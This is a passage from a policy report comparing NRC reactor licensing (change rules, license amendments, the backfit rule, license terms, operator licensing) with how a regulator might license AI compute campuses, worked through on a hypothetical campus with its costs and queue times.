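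Under 50.59, each change becomes part of the description against which the company judges the next one. This baseline would also move faster for an AI model than for a reactor. If a developer made its model 10 percent more capable each month, by whatever measure the regulator used, and each step counted as minimal, the model would be about three times as capable after a year. The regulator should therefore measure the total change since its last approval as well as the change since the last update.

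Companies could also combine changes so that an improvement hides a new risk. The NRC raised this concern in 1999 about evaluations of several changes at once. At the campus, a developer might introduce a more capable model with a stricter filter and claim that the overall risk had stayed the same. The evaluation should cover what would happen if the filter failed.

When the company cannot answer one of the questions, the safest rule is to require approval. This would send many new models to the regulator at first. As testing improved, developers could answer more of the questions themselves.

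### Approving future changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices that use AI, such as software that looks for signs of disease in X-rays. A manufacturer normally needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. That requirement would discourage manufacturers from retraining their software on better data, so since December 2022 federal law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can later make the changes in the plan without another application.

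The FDA's guidance for AI software, finalized in December 2024, calls for a plan with three parts. The first lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and deliver the update, including the scores the new version must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and in combination. If an update fails its tests, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan.

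A plan for software that detects strokes on brain scans might allow retraining with images from a new brand of scanner. The new version would have to find at least as many strokes as the old one in a fixed set of scans, without raising more false alarms. The manufacturer could not use the plan to make the software detect brain tumors, because that would be a new intended use.

Under 50.59, a reactor company can evaluate a change that nobody foresaw when the NRC issued the license, but it has to judge for itself what counts as minimal. An FDA plan covers only the changes it lists, and the FDA agrees to the tests and passing scores beforehand. The NRC's proposed modelling programs are closer to the FDA's approach, since the NRC would approve a process for making future changes. The NRC cites the FDA as a precedent for these programs, but it refers to 2023 guidance on whether to trust computer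 simulations, not to the FDA's change plans.

On the example campus, an advance plan would work well for new accelerators. It could allow chips up to four times as fast as the old ones if the two measures of computing use agreed within 5 percent, a stop command worked within five minutes and the data limits were still met. One approval could cover all eight halls over a four-year replacement cycle, and the company would apply again only if it wanted chips faster than that or different protections. Routine scheduler updates could have a similar plan.

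A developer could also get advance approval for small updates to a finished model, such as training it to refuse a newly discovered kind of dangerous request. The plan would limit the amount of extra training and require the model to score no higher than before on tests of hacking and weapons skills. Advance approval would be much less suitable for a new training method or a new frontier model. The FDA can compare a device's answers with confirmed diagnoses for one stated use, but a general-purpose model has no single use, and its developer cannot set a passing score for an ability no one has thought to test.

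## Getting approval for a change: license amendments

If the 50.59 test shows that a change needs approval, the company applies to the NRC for a license amendment. Companies submitted 456 such requests for operating reactors in the year to June 2026. 10 CFR 50.90 to 50.92, which are in force, set out the procedure. The NRC's July 2026 proposal, which is not final, would reduce the number of amendments a company needs while building a reactor.

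### From application to decision

The company describes the change and explains, under oath, why it is safe. It must also analyze whether the change involves "significant hazards", because the answer affects when the amendment can take effect.

Under the NRC's staff manual, *License Amendment Review Procedures* (2020), staff first check that the application contains enough information to review, which generally takes 30 days. The NRC then publishes a notice, usually in a batch that appears every two weeks. The public has 30 days to comment and at least 60 days to request a hearing. The NRC normally cannot issue the amendment until the comment period ends, so even a simple change takes about two months.

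The reviewers draft their safety evaluation before they send the company any questions. Each question has to match a gap in the draft, which discourages reviewers from asking for information they don't need. In the final version, they explain why the change meets the regulations. The NRC must find reasonable assurance that operation will not endanger the public, as it did for the original license.

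Staff may not base an approval on a company's voluntary promise, because the company could later break it without violating its license. If the promise matters, the company has to put it in the license or in a document with its own rules for changes. A compute regulator could treat AI developers' published safety frameworks the same way.

When NRC staff plan to refuse a request, managers first call the company and offer it a few days to withdraw or ask for a public meeting. If the company withdraws, the NRC announces the withdrawal but keeps the staff's draft reasons in an internal memo. The number of formal denials therefore understates how often the NRC rejects a change. A compute regulator should publish its reasons in these cases, leaving out security details, so that other companies can avoid the same mistakes.

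### The "no significant hazards consideration" finding

Under 50.92, a change involves no significant hazards consideration if the answer to all three of these questions is no:

1. Would it significantly increase the probability or consequences of an accident the company has already analyzed?
2. Could it create a new or different kind of accident?
3. Would it significantly reduce a margin of safety?

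The NRC can then put the amendment into effect immediately and hold any requested hearing afterwards. The finding affects only the timing of the hearing, so staff must still decide separately whether the change is safe enough to approve.

The questions resemble the 50.59 criteria but set a higher threshold, so a change can need an amendment and still not have to wait for a hearing.

Congress gave the NRC this power in 1983, after a court ruling about Three Mile Island. In 1980 the NRC had let the plant's owner vent radioactive krypton gas from the damaged reactor's containment without first holding a hearing that local residents wanted. One of them, Steven Sholly, sued, and the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the NRC had to hold a requested hearing first, even if a change posed no significant hazard.

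The NRC has since become more willing to find that a change involves no significant hazards. In 1986 it gave increases in a reactor's power as an example of a change likely to involve significant hazards. After reviewing many of these increases, its staff now expect to be able to propose a finding of no significant hazards for most of them. A compute regulator could similarly treat the first refit with much faster chips as significant, then relax its position if later refits cause no trouble. This would be harder with new frontier models, which lack an agreed baseline.

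### Faster routes

A company that cannot wait for the ordinary procedure can use one of these routes, provided that the change involves no significant hazards.

| Route | When it applies | Public comment before the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Exigent, with a Federal Register notice | The company needs a decision before a 30-day comment period could end | 14 days |
| Exigent, with a notice in local media | Even 14 days would be too long | Several working days, for a total of about seven from application to decision |
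| Emergency | Delay would shut the plant down, reduce its power, or stop it from restarting or returning to full power | None; the public can comment afterwards |

In each case, the public can still request a hearing after the NRC issues the amendment. A company that claims an emergency must also explain why it could not have applied earlier.

The emergency route exists largely to prevent unnecessary shutdowns. That standard would be too loose for the example campus, where almost any request could qualify because one idle hall loses $187,500 an hour in rent. A compute regulator should reserve the route for urgent threats to the public, such as a flaw that attackers are already using. Even the 14-day comment period would be long for a developer, since the campus could finish six training runs of 10²⁶ operations in that time.

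### How many requests the NRC handles

The figures below are for operating reactors and come from the NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties*, which covers the period to June 2026. The scheduled date is the date the NRC gives the company after accepting its request.

| Quarter | Requests submitted | Reviews completed | Completed by the scheduled date | Requests open at the end |
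|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 98 | 111 | 94.6% | 192 |
| October–December 2025 | 100 | 41 | 90.0% | 256 |
| January–March 2026 | 145 | 124 | 60.5% | 278 |
| April–June 2026 | 113 | 79 | 93.5% | 310 |

Since May 2025, the NRC has aimed to complete each review within 12 months, half the previous limit of 24. This period runs from the end of the acceptance review to the final safety evaluation, according to the NRC's *Generic schedules*. In every quarter, at least 98 percent of the reviews the agency completed were on time. Nine of these took more than 12 months but counted as on time because the NRC had accepted them under the previous limit.

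The number of open requests still rose by more than 60 percent in nine months. A 43-day government shutdown in the autumn of 2025 caused much of the increase, but requests also outnumbered completed reviews in each of the next two quarters. To keep up with 456 requests a year, the NRC would have to complete 28 percent more reviews than the 355 it managed. At 355 reviews a year, it would need about ten and a half months to clear the 310 open requests, even if no new ones arrived.

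The timeliness figures did not show this problem because they cover only finished reviews. A compute regulator should therefore also publish the number and age of pending requests.

A contested hearing can add delay when the finding does not apply. In March 2026 the NRC proposed faster hearings on most license applications to meet its deadlines even when someone objects, according to Nuclear News' *NRC looks to streamline hearing timelines under new rule* (2026).

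### Vogtle's changes during construction

The builders of Vogtle 3 and 4 needed amendments much more often than a typical operating plant does. The NRC issued the combined licenses in February 2012. It had reached amendment 56 by the end of 2016 (NRC, 2016) and amendment 190 for Unit 3 by March 2023 (NRC, *Southern Nuclear Operating Company, Inc., Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 3*, 2023). That is about 11 a year through 2016 and 22 a year after that. Roberts counts 215 approvals for the two units between 2012 and 2022, including exemptions and permission to use alternative methods.

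Many of these changes needed approval because the certified AP1000 design fixed too much detail in advance. Tier 1 of the design documents contains the principal design descriptions and the acceptance criteria for the finished plant, and Tier 2 contains the supporting detail. Southern Nuclear could change most of Tier 2 without NRC approval if the change passed a test like the one in 50.59, but it needed approval to change Tier 1 and certain starred items in Tier 2.

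To change an acceptance criterion at Vogtle, Southern Nuclear needed both a license amendment and an exemption from the rule that certified the design. In one case, it requested both to correct editorial errors in Tier 1 and make it consistent with Tier 2. The NRC now acknowledges that some Tier 1 changes at Vogtle may not have been important to safety.

Amendment 190 had a different cause. The technical specifications required an emergency water tank and its automatic controls to be available during certain shutdown conditions, even before the reactor had ever run. Fresh fuel gives off almost no heat, so the water had little to cool. The amendment lifted the requirement until the first chain reaction.

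The NRC's reviews don't seem to have held up construction. Nist and Lopez-Santiago report that the agency almost always finished by the date the company requested. But senior managers had made every Vogtle request a high priority and assigned dedicated staff. A compute regulator with dozens of campuses to oversee could not give all of them the same treatment.

In July 2024, after both reactors had entered service, Southern Nuclear asked to move all Tier 1 information and starred items into ordinary Tier 2. The NRC replied that this raised policy questions better suited to a new rule, and the company withdrew the request two months later.

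The July 2026 proposal would make much of that change. Public comments closed on August 31, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). In future designs, Tier 1 would describe in general terms what equipment must do and list the acceptance criteria. Companies could alter Tier 1 design descriptions without approval if the change passed a test like 50.59. To alter an acceptance criterion, they would still need an amendment but no longer an exemption. For the AP1000, the starred items would become ordinary Tier 2 information.

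The NRC also found that removing detail from Tier 1 could be dangerous. The existing test for changes to Tier 2 does not cover all the equipment meant to limit severe accidents, so in the worst case a company could permanently remove some of it without approval. Tier 1 usually contains enough detail to prevent this. The NRC therefore proposes to extend the test to all severe accidents before relying less on Tier 1. A compute regulator that leaves a detail out of a license should likewise check that its test for changes still protects what the detail was meant to protect.

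### The queue at the example campus

The example campus re-equips one hall every six months. If each refit needed a 12-month amendment, two amendments would always be pending. If the new chips sat idle until approval, each hall would lose a quarter of its equipment's four-year life, worth about $780 million. The loss would be closer to $390 million if the owner could rent out the chips at half price for work that needed no approval.

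The owner could avoid the wait by applying a year before delivery. But it would then have to describe chips that might not yet be on sale, and it would need another amendment if the supplier changed them.

Software changes would add more requests than hardware changes. The table counts requests from the cloud company and the developer together. Its figures are new assumptions, except those for the two refits and the fortnightly scheduler updates.

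| Change | Number a year | Share needing approval | Amendments a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-equipped hall | 2 | All | 2 |
| Scheduler update | 26 | 1 in 13 | 2 |
| New training method or frontier model | 12 | Half | 6 |
| New tenant | 10 | 1 in 5 | 2 |
| Total | 50 | | 12 |

Just 38 such campuses would submit as many requests as all 95 operating US reactors did in the year to June 2026.

Suppose the regulator assigns one team to the campus, and the team reviews one request at a time.

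| Time per review | Reviews the team can finish in a year | Growth of the queue in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1 | 11 |
| 3 months | 4 | 8 |
| 2 months | 6 | 6 |
| 1 month | 12 | None |

The queue therefore stops growing when a review takes one month. With 12-month reviews, the regulator would need 12 teams for this campus alone, and 12 requests would always be pending. A developer that waited a year to use a new training method would also fall behind its competitors.

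One month would still be too slow, because requests arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. In a standard queueing model with random arrivals and review times, the average time from application to decision is the average review time divided by the share of time the team is free. If reviews average 24 days and requests arrive every 30 days on average, the team is free 20 percent of the time and the average company waits 120 days for a decision. If reviews average 15 days, the average wait falls to 30 days. The regulator should therefore aim for about two weeks of work per request.

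Under the NRC's ordinary procedure, the public notice period would make each request take at least two months, so about two requests would always be pending. Hiring more staff would not change this.

### Approving a range in advance

An advance plan modeled on the FDA's, covering new chips and routine scheduler updates, would cut the campus's amendments from 12 a year to about eight. A single team could then spend six weeks on each amendment without the queue growing.

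The NRC did something similar at Vogtle. In December 2017 Southern Nuclear asked for a license condition that would let it apply the ordinary Tier 2 test to changes in starred items. The NRC's safety evaluation lists six supplements to the application, the last from September 2018. Such an approval can take most of a year, but it makes many later requests unnecessary.

Most of the campus's remaining requests would concern new training methods and frontier models, which are poorly suited to advance approval.

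### Automatic approval after a deadline

Under another arrangement, a change would take effect unless the regulator objected by a fixed date. Companies could plan around that date, and the regulator would have a strong reason to finish on time. At the NRC, a change does not take effect just because a deadline has passed. When one complex amendment took more than two years, the agency had to send Congress a report, but the company still needed the agency's approval.

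In the first quarter of 2026, the NRC missed its scheduled date for 49 of the 124 reviews it completed, mostly by a few days. If missing the date had meant automatic approval, all 49 changes could have taken effect before the agency issued a decision. If the deadline had allowed 10 percent more time, the number would have been six.

A regulator could also respond to a strict deadline by refusing any request it had not finished reviewing. Automatic approval therefore best suits changes that would do little harm if the regulator overlooked a problem, such as a new film studio renting part of a hall. It should not apply to a model with untested abilities, because the model could then be released without a review during a staff shortage or government shutdown.

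### Provisional approval with a later review

The regulator could instead make a quick initial check, let the change go ahead under restrictions and complete its review later. In 2016 Southern Nuclear asked the NRC for this kind of flexibility, through an "Interim Amendment Request process" to deal with unexpected problems during construction. Part 53, which is in force, goes further for combined licenses. Until the NRC confirms that the plant is ready to operate, a company may start building a change that needs approval, as long as it applies for the amendment within 45 days.

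If the NRC refuses the amendment, the company has to undo the work at its own expense, but the unfinished reactor poses no radiation risk in the meantime.

The example campus could use provisional approval for new chips and most scheduler updates. The operator would keep the previous software ready and return to it within an hour if the regulator found a fault. Until the review was complete, new chips could run frontier workloads at up to the old hall's total speed, so the existing repair deadlines would provide the same protection.

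A new model is harder to undo, because the operator can delete its own copy of the weights but not a stolen one. The regulator could still let the developer study the model on the campus, with no outside users, at most 100 running copies, and the 10-megabit limit on outgoing data. Customers would get access only after the full review.

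## Setting the license term: forty-year reactors and four-year accelerators

Section 103c of the Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC license a commercial reactor for up to forty years and then renew the license. Congress chose that limit for what the NRC calls "economic and antitrust reasons" (quoted in Burdick, Wagner and Gehin 2025, *Recommendations to Improve Nuclear Licensing*), not because reactors wear out at that age. Utilities took about forty years to pay off a large power station, and an end date reassured people who feared that private utilities would gain a permanent monopoly.

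The forty-year term still influenced engineering. Designers of some parts assumed the parts had to last forty years, so a financial limit became a technical one in some cases.

### Renewing a reactor license

Part 54 of the NRC's regulations covers license renewal. A company can apply up to twenty years before its license expires, and each renewal adds up to twenty years. The NRC assumes that inspections and maintenance already keep most of the plant in line with its license, so the review concentrates on the aging of passive, long-lived parts. These are parts that work without moving and that the company does not replace on a fixed schedule, such as the reactor vessel, the containment building, and many pipes and cables. The review leaves out diesel generators because regular tests would show them deteriorating.

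For each of these parts, the company explains how aging could damage it and how staff will detect and manage that damage. It also redoes calculations that assumed a forty-year life. For example, neutrons from the core slowly make the vessel's steel more brittle, so engineers have to show that the vessel will still be tough enough after sixty years.

When the NRC renews a license, it keeps the plant's existing requirements and adds programs for managing aging. It does not ask whether the plant would meet the standards for a new reactor. A compute regulator that copied this review would examine the example campus's concrete, cables and cooling pipes, but not the models or the accelerators, which the owner replaces on a schedule.

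The NRC renewed its first power reactor licenses in 2000, for Calvert Cliffs in Maryland. It first granted second renewals in December 2019, allowing two reactors at Turkey Point in Florida to run for eighty years. But in 2022 the commissioners decided that the NRC's general environmental study covered only first renewals, and they made Turkey Point's licenses expire twenty years earlier until the staff finished a new review in 2024.

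If a power company applies to renew a reactor's license at least five years before it expires, the license stays in force until the NRC decides. The owner of Indian Point, north of New York City, applied in 2007. Unit 2's license was due to expire in September 2013, but the reactor ran on it for five more years before the NRC renewed it.

Renewal reviews are now much faster. Power Magazine reports that Executive Order 14300 set a 12-month deadline for decisions on the continued operation of existing plants, and that the NRC finished its review of the Robinson plant ahead of that deadline. Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026) reports that the 2026 reviews of second renewals for both Robinson and Hatch took 12 months or less. An NRC official said the one-year schedule depended on a high-quality application and good communication with the company.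 The plants' earlier aging reviews also helped, and no compute facility has been through one.

The NRC's July 2026 proposal would allow renewals of up to forty years and remove the limit on how early a company can apply. According to Power Magazine, the agency bases this on experience showing that companies find and fix aging problems in good time. The NRC's chairman said the change opens a path to 100 years of operation, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026). A plant would need three renewals to reach that age under the current rule and two under the proposal.

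Burdick and colleagues, who work at Idaho National Laboratory, want Congress to lengthen the first license to sixty years. They argue that the NRC could have dealt at the start with everything renewal reviews have found. They would keep the longer term optional because analyzing sixty years of aging costs more. The hole in the vessel lid at Davis-Besse gives their argument some support, because inspectors found it after about 24 years of operation, well before any renewal was due. For aging equipment, frequent inspection seems to matter more than the license's end date.

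### Licenses without an end date

The NRC's *Non-Power Production or Utilization Facility License Renewal* (2024), a final rule in force since January 2025, abolished fixed license terms for facilities used for research or medical therapy, including most research reactors. Testing facilities and commercial plants that do not generate power still have to renew their licenses.

The agency had struggled with these renewals for decades. Until 1976 they were mostly paperwork, but then it began repeating the full technical review each time. It suspended the work after the accident at Three Mile Island, and later issued many twenty-year renewals in a short period. Those began to expire in the late 1990s, as the first forty-year licenses were also ending. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRC postponed many of the resulting applications, and reviews took years while the reactors kept running.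 A compute regulator could easily end up with the same backlog, because campuses licensed during the same building boom would come up for renewal together.

The NRC also found that some safety analysis reports no longer described the facility properly. Most of these reactors belong to universities, and some have a single part-time employee. Operators had to submit the report only at renewal, but the new rule requires them to update it at least every five years. The NRC expects the rule as a whole to save the facilities $5.5 million and the agency $12 million over twenty years.

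NRC staff argued in 2008 that most research reactors run at such mild temperatures, pressures and radiation levels that, with maintenance and repair, they "can have indefinite lives". A data center's building could also last indefinitely with maintenance and repair. But a research reactor's hazard also stays much the same from decade to decade, so the NRC loses little by not reopening the license.

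Power reactor licenses in Britain and France have no fixed expiry date, but the company must carry out a periodic safety review at least every ten years. European Union law requires the same of its member states. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide to these reviews lists 14 topics, including the design, the condition of the equipment, the accident analysis and lessons from other plants. The company compares the plant with modern standards and proposes improvements. An American company does not have to make this comparison to renew its license.

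In Britain the operator must make every improvement that is "reasonably practicable", meaning it can refuse one only if the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. France has used its reviews to demand large changes. In February 2021 its nuclear regulator set the conditions for 32 of the country's oldest reactors to run beyond forty years. EDF, which operates them, had to bring their safety closer to that of its newest design, partly by reducing the chance that a molten core would burn through the floor. But EDF could install some of the equipment several years after each reactor's review. With reviews ten years apart, a plant can therefore wait much longer than ten years for an improvement.

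The NRC does not require periodic safety reviews. It relies on continuous inspection and its power to order improvements at any time, subject to the backfit rule.

### The backfit rule

After Three Mile Island, the NRC held reactor companies to stricter operating standards. According to the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), the companies complained that its emphasis on detailed rules distracted them from significant safety issues. The backfit rule, 10 CFR 50.109, was partly a response to these complaints. A federal appeals court threw out the 1985 version for letting cost into decisions about adequate protection. The NRC issued a corrected version in 1988, and the same court upheld it the next year.

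A backfit can be a change to a plant's equipment or design, or to the procedures or organization needed to run it. It may come from a new regulation or from NRC staff changing how they interpret an old one. Before imposing a backfit, the NRC must normally show that it would substantially increase the overall protection of the public and that the increase justifies the cost. The analysis covers the reduction in accident risk, workers' exposure to radiation, the cost of installation and downtime, and any danger from making the plant more complicated.

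The NRC can skip the cost-benefit test in three situations:

- the plant does not comply with its license, the NRC's rules or the company's own written commitments;
- the change is necessary for adequate protection;
- the NRC is redefining how much protection counts as adequate.

After Fukushima, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission used the exception for adequate protection to order every plant to prepare portable pumps and generators for a long loss of power.

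#### A requirement that passed and one that failed

The NRC's 1988 rule on station blackout, the loss of all alternating-current power, passed the test. Companies had to show that their plants could keep the core cool for a set time during a blackout. The NRC estimated that the rule would cost the industry about $60 million and spare the public 145,000 person-rem of total radiation exposure (1 rem each to 1,000 people is 1,000 person-rem). That comes to about $414 per person-rem, well below the $1,000 the NRC was then willing to spend.

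In 2012 NRC staff recommended requiring filters on the vents of 31 American reactors with containments like those at Fukushima or closely related designs. A filter would trap much of the radioactive material if operators had to release steam to save the containment, and would cost roughly $15 million per reactor. The benefits the staff could quantify were smaller than the cost because such an accident was so unlikely. The staff relied instead on arguments that were harder to quantify, such as the value of another layer of defense. In 2013 the commissioners ordered stronger vents without requiring filters, and in 2015 they ended work on a filter rule.

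The two cases differ mainly in how much of the benefit the NRC could quantify. Diesel generators fail often enough to provide data, so the agency could estimate how much a blackout rule would help. It had much less evidence about what a filter would achieve after a core had melted.

#### The proposed changes

In September 2026 the NRC proposed to revise its backfit rule, which governs how it imposes new requirements on existing plants. Hale lists this as one of ten changes in docket NRC-2025-1138. In February, NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) had scheduled the proposal for May and the final rule for November 23, so the proposal came out about four months late. The existing rule applies until a revised version takes effect.

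The July proposal would also stop the NRC from ordering changes to a certified standard reactor design merely to make plants more alike. This follows from the executive order, which, as the NRC explains, told the agency to set "stringent thresholds" for demanding design changes once construction is under way.

### How long an accelerator lasts

Nvidia released the A100 in 2020 and the H100 in 2022, then moved to a yearly schedule. Its Blackwell chips began shipping in late 2024, an improved version followed in 2025, and the company planned Rubin for the second half of 2026 and Rubin Ultra for 2027. An owner who re-equips a hall every four years therefore skips several releases each time. Over a forty-year license, each hall on the example campus would go through ten sets of equipment. If energy efficiency kept improving by 40 percent a year throughout, which is very unlikely, the tenth set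 would do about 180,000 times as much work as the first on the same electricity.

Companies disagree about how long the chips remain useful. In their accounts, they depreciate servers, spreading the cost of each over its expected life. Microsoft and Alphabet use six years. In January 2025 Meta lengthened its estimate for most servers to five and a half years, while Amazon shortened its estimate for some equipment from six years to five because AI technology was developing faster.

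Michael Burry, the investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, argued in November 2025 that the large cloud companies were depreciating their equipment over far too many years. He put its useful life at two to three years and estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied that customers chose four to six years based on experience, and that A100s were still heavily used. The cloud company CoreWeave said that when a contract for a group of H100s ended, it rented them out again at about 95 percent of the original price.

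The choice makes a big difference to reported profits. The table spreads the example campus's $25 billion of computing hardware over different periods.

| Expected life | Cost recorded each year |
|---|---|
| 3 years | $8.3 billion |
| 4 years | $6.3 billion |
| 5 years | $5.0 billion |
| 6 years | $4.2 billion |

The chips themselves can probably last longer than three years. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, during which 148 interruptions came from faulty GPUs and 72 from their memory. If each fault had meant replacing a chip, the failure rate would have been about 9 percent a year, and roughly two thirds of the original chips would still work after four years.

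An owner may replace working chips anyway, because a site's power is limited. At the assumed rent of $3 an hour, a fully used hall of new accelerators earns about $1.6 billion a year. Four-year-old chips do about a quarter as much work, so they might rent for 78 cents an hour and earn $430 million a year. Over the next four years, new chips would bring in almost $4.9 billion more than the old ones and cost about $3.1 billion. The old chips could then go to a site with spare electricity.

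Burry and his critics are therefore partly arguing about different things. A chip can work for six years and be worth renting throughout, yet operators can still move it out of the most crowded sites after four. The accounting life would be a poor basis for a license term because the company estimates it and can change it. The installation date is much easier to check. The regulator should also record where retired accelerators go, because they can still train models elsewhere.

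### Four ways to set a compute license's term

The regulator could **tie the term to the hardware**, so that each hall's license ended when the owner replaced its accelerators, or after four years at the latest. It could license the whole campus for **a short fixed term**, say two years. It could also issue **a license with no end date and a periodic review**, as in Britain, or **a license it could reopen** when a model passed a set level of capability. American hydropower licenses, which last for decades, often contain clauses that let the government reopen particular conditions, for example to protect fish.

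Two imagined events show how differently these would work. In month 5 of the license, a developer trains a model on the campus that is much better at hacking than any before it. In month 14, researchers find a way to shrink models to a tenth of their size with little loss of ability. A thief would then need to copy 200 gigabytes instead of two terabytes, so the 10-megabit-per-second limit on outgoing data would delay a theft by less than two days instead of 18.

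The table shows how long the regulator would wait for its next scheduled chance to tighten the conditions. It assumes that one hall's license ends every six months, starting in month 6, and that the fixed term and the review interval are both two years.

| Design | Better hacking model (month 5) | New way to shrink models (month 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Term tied to hardware | 1 month for the first hall, 43 for the last | 4 months for the first hall, 46 for the last |
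| Two-year fixed term | 19 months | 10 months |
| No end date, review every two years | 19 months | 10 months |
| Reopening at a set capability | None, once tests show the ability | No chance, unless the license lists this trigger too |

Tying the license term to the hardware is too slow for either event, but it suits building work such as rewiring, which can be done while the hall is empty and waiting for new accelerators. Closing a running hall would leave costly hardware idle. But the owner could delay new requirements by keeping its old chips, so the four-year maximum would be essential.

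A short fixed term puts the burden of proof on the company. If it can't show that the campus is still safe enough, the license ends. In practice the regulator would find it hard to let that happen. After two years, half the cost of the accelerators, $12.5 billion, would still be on the owner's books, and lenders would charge more for that risk. If reviews ran late, the regulator would probably copy the rule that keeps an expired reactor license in effect while its renewal is under review. The two-year term could then turn into five or six years, much as Indian Point kept operating for years after its original license term ended.

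With a periodic review, the campus keeps its license and the regulator can concentrate on what has changed. The regulator could also stagger the reviews to avoid the surge in work that overwhelmed the NRC's research reactor program. But a review achieves little if the regulator cannot require the improvements it recommends. A copy of the American backfit rule would require the regulator to justify each improvement, whereas the British test would require the company to justify refusing one.

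Reopening the license when a model reaches a set capability is the only one of the four options that responds directly to the model. Anthropic did something similar voluntarily when it applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4. The weak point is the testing, because a developer that wanted to avoid the trigger could test late or make little effort to bring out the model's abilities. Outside testers should therefore do some of it. The regulator would also need to decide what happens when a model trained elsewhere reaches that threshold. If the regulator had to reopen the license of every campus running similar models, its staff would face all those reviews at once.

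The best license for the example campus would probably have no end date, require a review every two years and let the regulator reopen it between reviews. Reasons to reopen it should include a serious new weakness in the protections as well as a more capable model. Permission to run frontier workloads could lapse if the company failed to submit its review on time, but not if the regulator was late. Requirements that involve rebuilding a hall could wait for the next refit unless the danger was urgent.

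### Who gains from protection against new requirements

The backfit rule mostly benefits companies that already have a license, and their lenders. A reactor owner may need decades to recover its investment, and few would build if the NRC could demand expensive changes whenever it liked. The public also benefits, because frequent changes can introduce new mistakes and a regulator that has to justify its demands is more likely to concentrate on the important ones.

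At a compute facility, these benefits are smaller and the drawbacks are larger. An owner that expects to replace its accelerators after four years does not need forty years of protection for them. The regulator will keep learning about the hazard, but the cost-benefit test would make it hard to act on what it learns. Suppose a new security control would cost the campus $50 million and last four years, or $12.5 million a year, and that a theft of weights would cause $10 billion of harm. The control would be worth its cost if it cut the yearly chance of theft by at least 0.125 percentage points. Nobody has the data to show whether it would, so the control could fail the test, as the vent filters did. The regulator would then have to treat almost every improvement as necessary for adequate protection, which would make the test meaningless.

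Protection also favors companies that got their licenses early. If a tighter limit on outgoing data applied only to new campuses, older ones would be cheaper to run. They would also attract thieves, who can choose the weakest site that holds the weights they want. Reactor accidents are different, because older equipment at one reactor does not make accidents at others less likely.

A compute regulator could therefore give companies more or less time to meet a new requirement, depending on what they would have to change. A company that had built its walls, cabling and power supply to an approved design could keep them until the next refit. It would get only short notice of changes to data limits, model tests or stop commands, because it can usually make those changes in software.

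The backfit rule's duty to give reasons is worth copying in full. When the Commerce Department's letter led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, the government had not followed any published threshold for danger. The backfit rule requires a written evaluation of the purpose and reasons even for an urgent demand based on adequate protection, though the NRC can act first and complete the evaluation afterwards. A compute regulator could meet that requirement without delaying an emergency order, and the company would have something specific to challenge in court.

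## Licensing the people who run the facility

A company needs an operating license to run a reactor, and the people at the controls need their own licenses from the NRC under 10 CFR Part 55, which is in force. eCFR's *Part 55—Operators' Licenses* defines "controls" as equipment that directly changes the reactor's power level or its reactivity, the tendency of the chain reaction to speed up or slow down. An *operator* may handle the controls, and a *senior operator* may also direct other operators. Trainees may practice on the real controls only under the direction of a license holder who is present.

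### How someone becomes a reactor operator

Under industry standards that the NRC accepts, a new operator typically has a high school diploma and about three years of power plant experience. A senior operator usually has either worked as a licensed operator or earned a technical degree and then gained experience at a nuclear plant. The company that runs the plant trains candidates for roughly 18 to 24 months. Each candidate must make at least five significant changes to power or reactivity before applying, either on the plant or on a simulator that copies it. The company must also show that it needs another operator and ask the NRC to examine the candidate.

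The written exam for operators has 75 questions, drawn from 14 topics such as reactor theory, emergency systems and radiation safety. The pass mark is 80 percent. Senior operators answer 25 more questions, on topics such as operating limits and choosing emergency procedures, and must score at least 70 percent on those and 80 percent overall.

In the operating test, examiners create faults on the simulator and watch how the candidates respond as a team. They also walk each candidate through the plant and ask them to do particular tasks. NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) reports that the agency has recently merged a separate test of basic theory into the written exam, and that it now grades mistakes in the operating test more by how much they matter for safety.

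Companies can write the exams themselves. Callan (1997), in *Proposed Rule*, asked the NRC's commissioners to make this compulsory, but the rule they adopted in 1999 made it optional. The NRC must approve each exam in advance and can take over writing them.

About nine in ten applicants have passed the exam in recent years, but the pass rate is a poor measure of its difficulty because companies put forward only the people they consider ready. Someone who fails can reapply after two months. The wait rises to six months after a second failure and two years after each later one.

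The license lasts six years and covers one facility. To keep it, the holder must take an operating test every year, have a medical examination every two years, and retrain continuously in cycles of up to two years that include a written exam. A holder who works fewer than five 12-hour shifts (or seven 8-hour ones) in a quarter must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to the controls.

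Another rule, 10 CFR 50.54(m), sets the minimum crew. A plant with one running reactor needs two senior operators and two operators on each shift. One of the senior operators must be in the control room at all times, and one license holder must stay at the controls.

### What Three Mile Island changed

On March 28, 1979, the crew on duty at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, all held NRC licenses. Early that morning, Unit 2 lost the pumps that supplied its steam generators, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open. The light for the valve on the control panel went out anyway, because it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The crew saw the water level rising in one tank and worried about overfilling the system, as they had been trained to, so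 they cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half the core melted.

President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island accident found that the plant's license candidates had scored above the national average on the NRC's exams. But the simulator they trained on could not show the water level rising while the pressure fell, as happened on the morning of the accident. Candidates could also fail the section on emergency procedures and still pass the exam on their overall average. The kind of valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island had also stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in 1977. The crew there noticed in time, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

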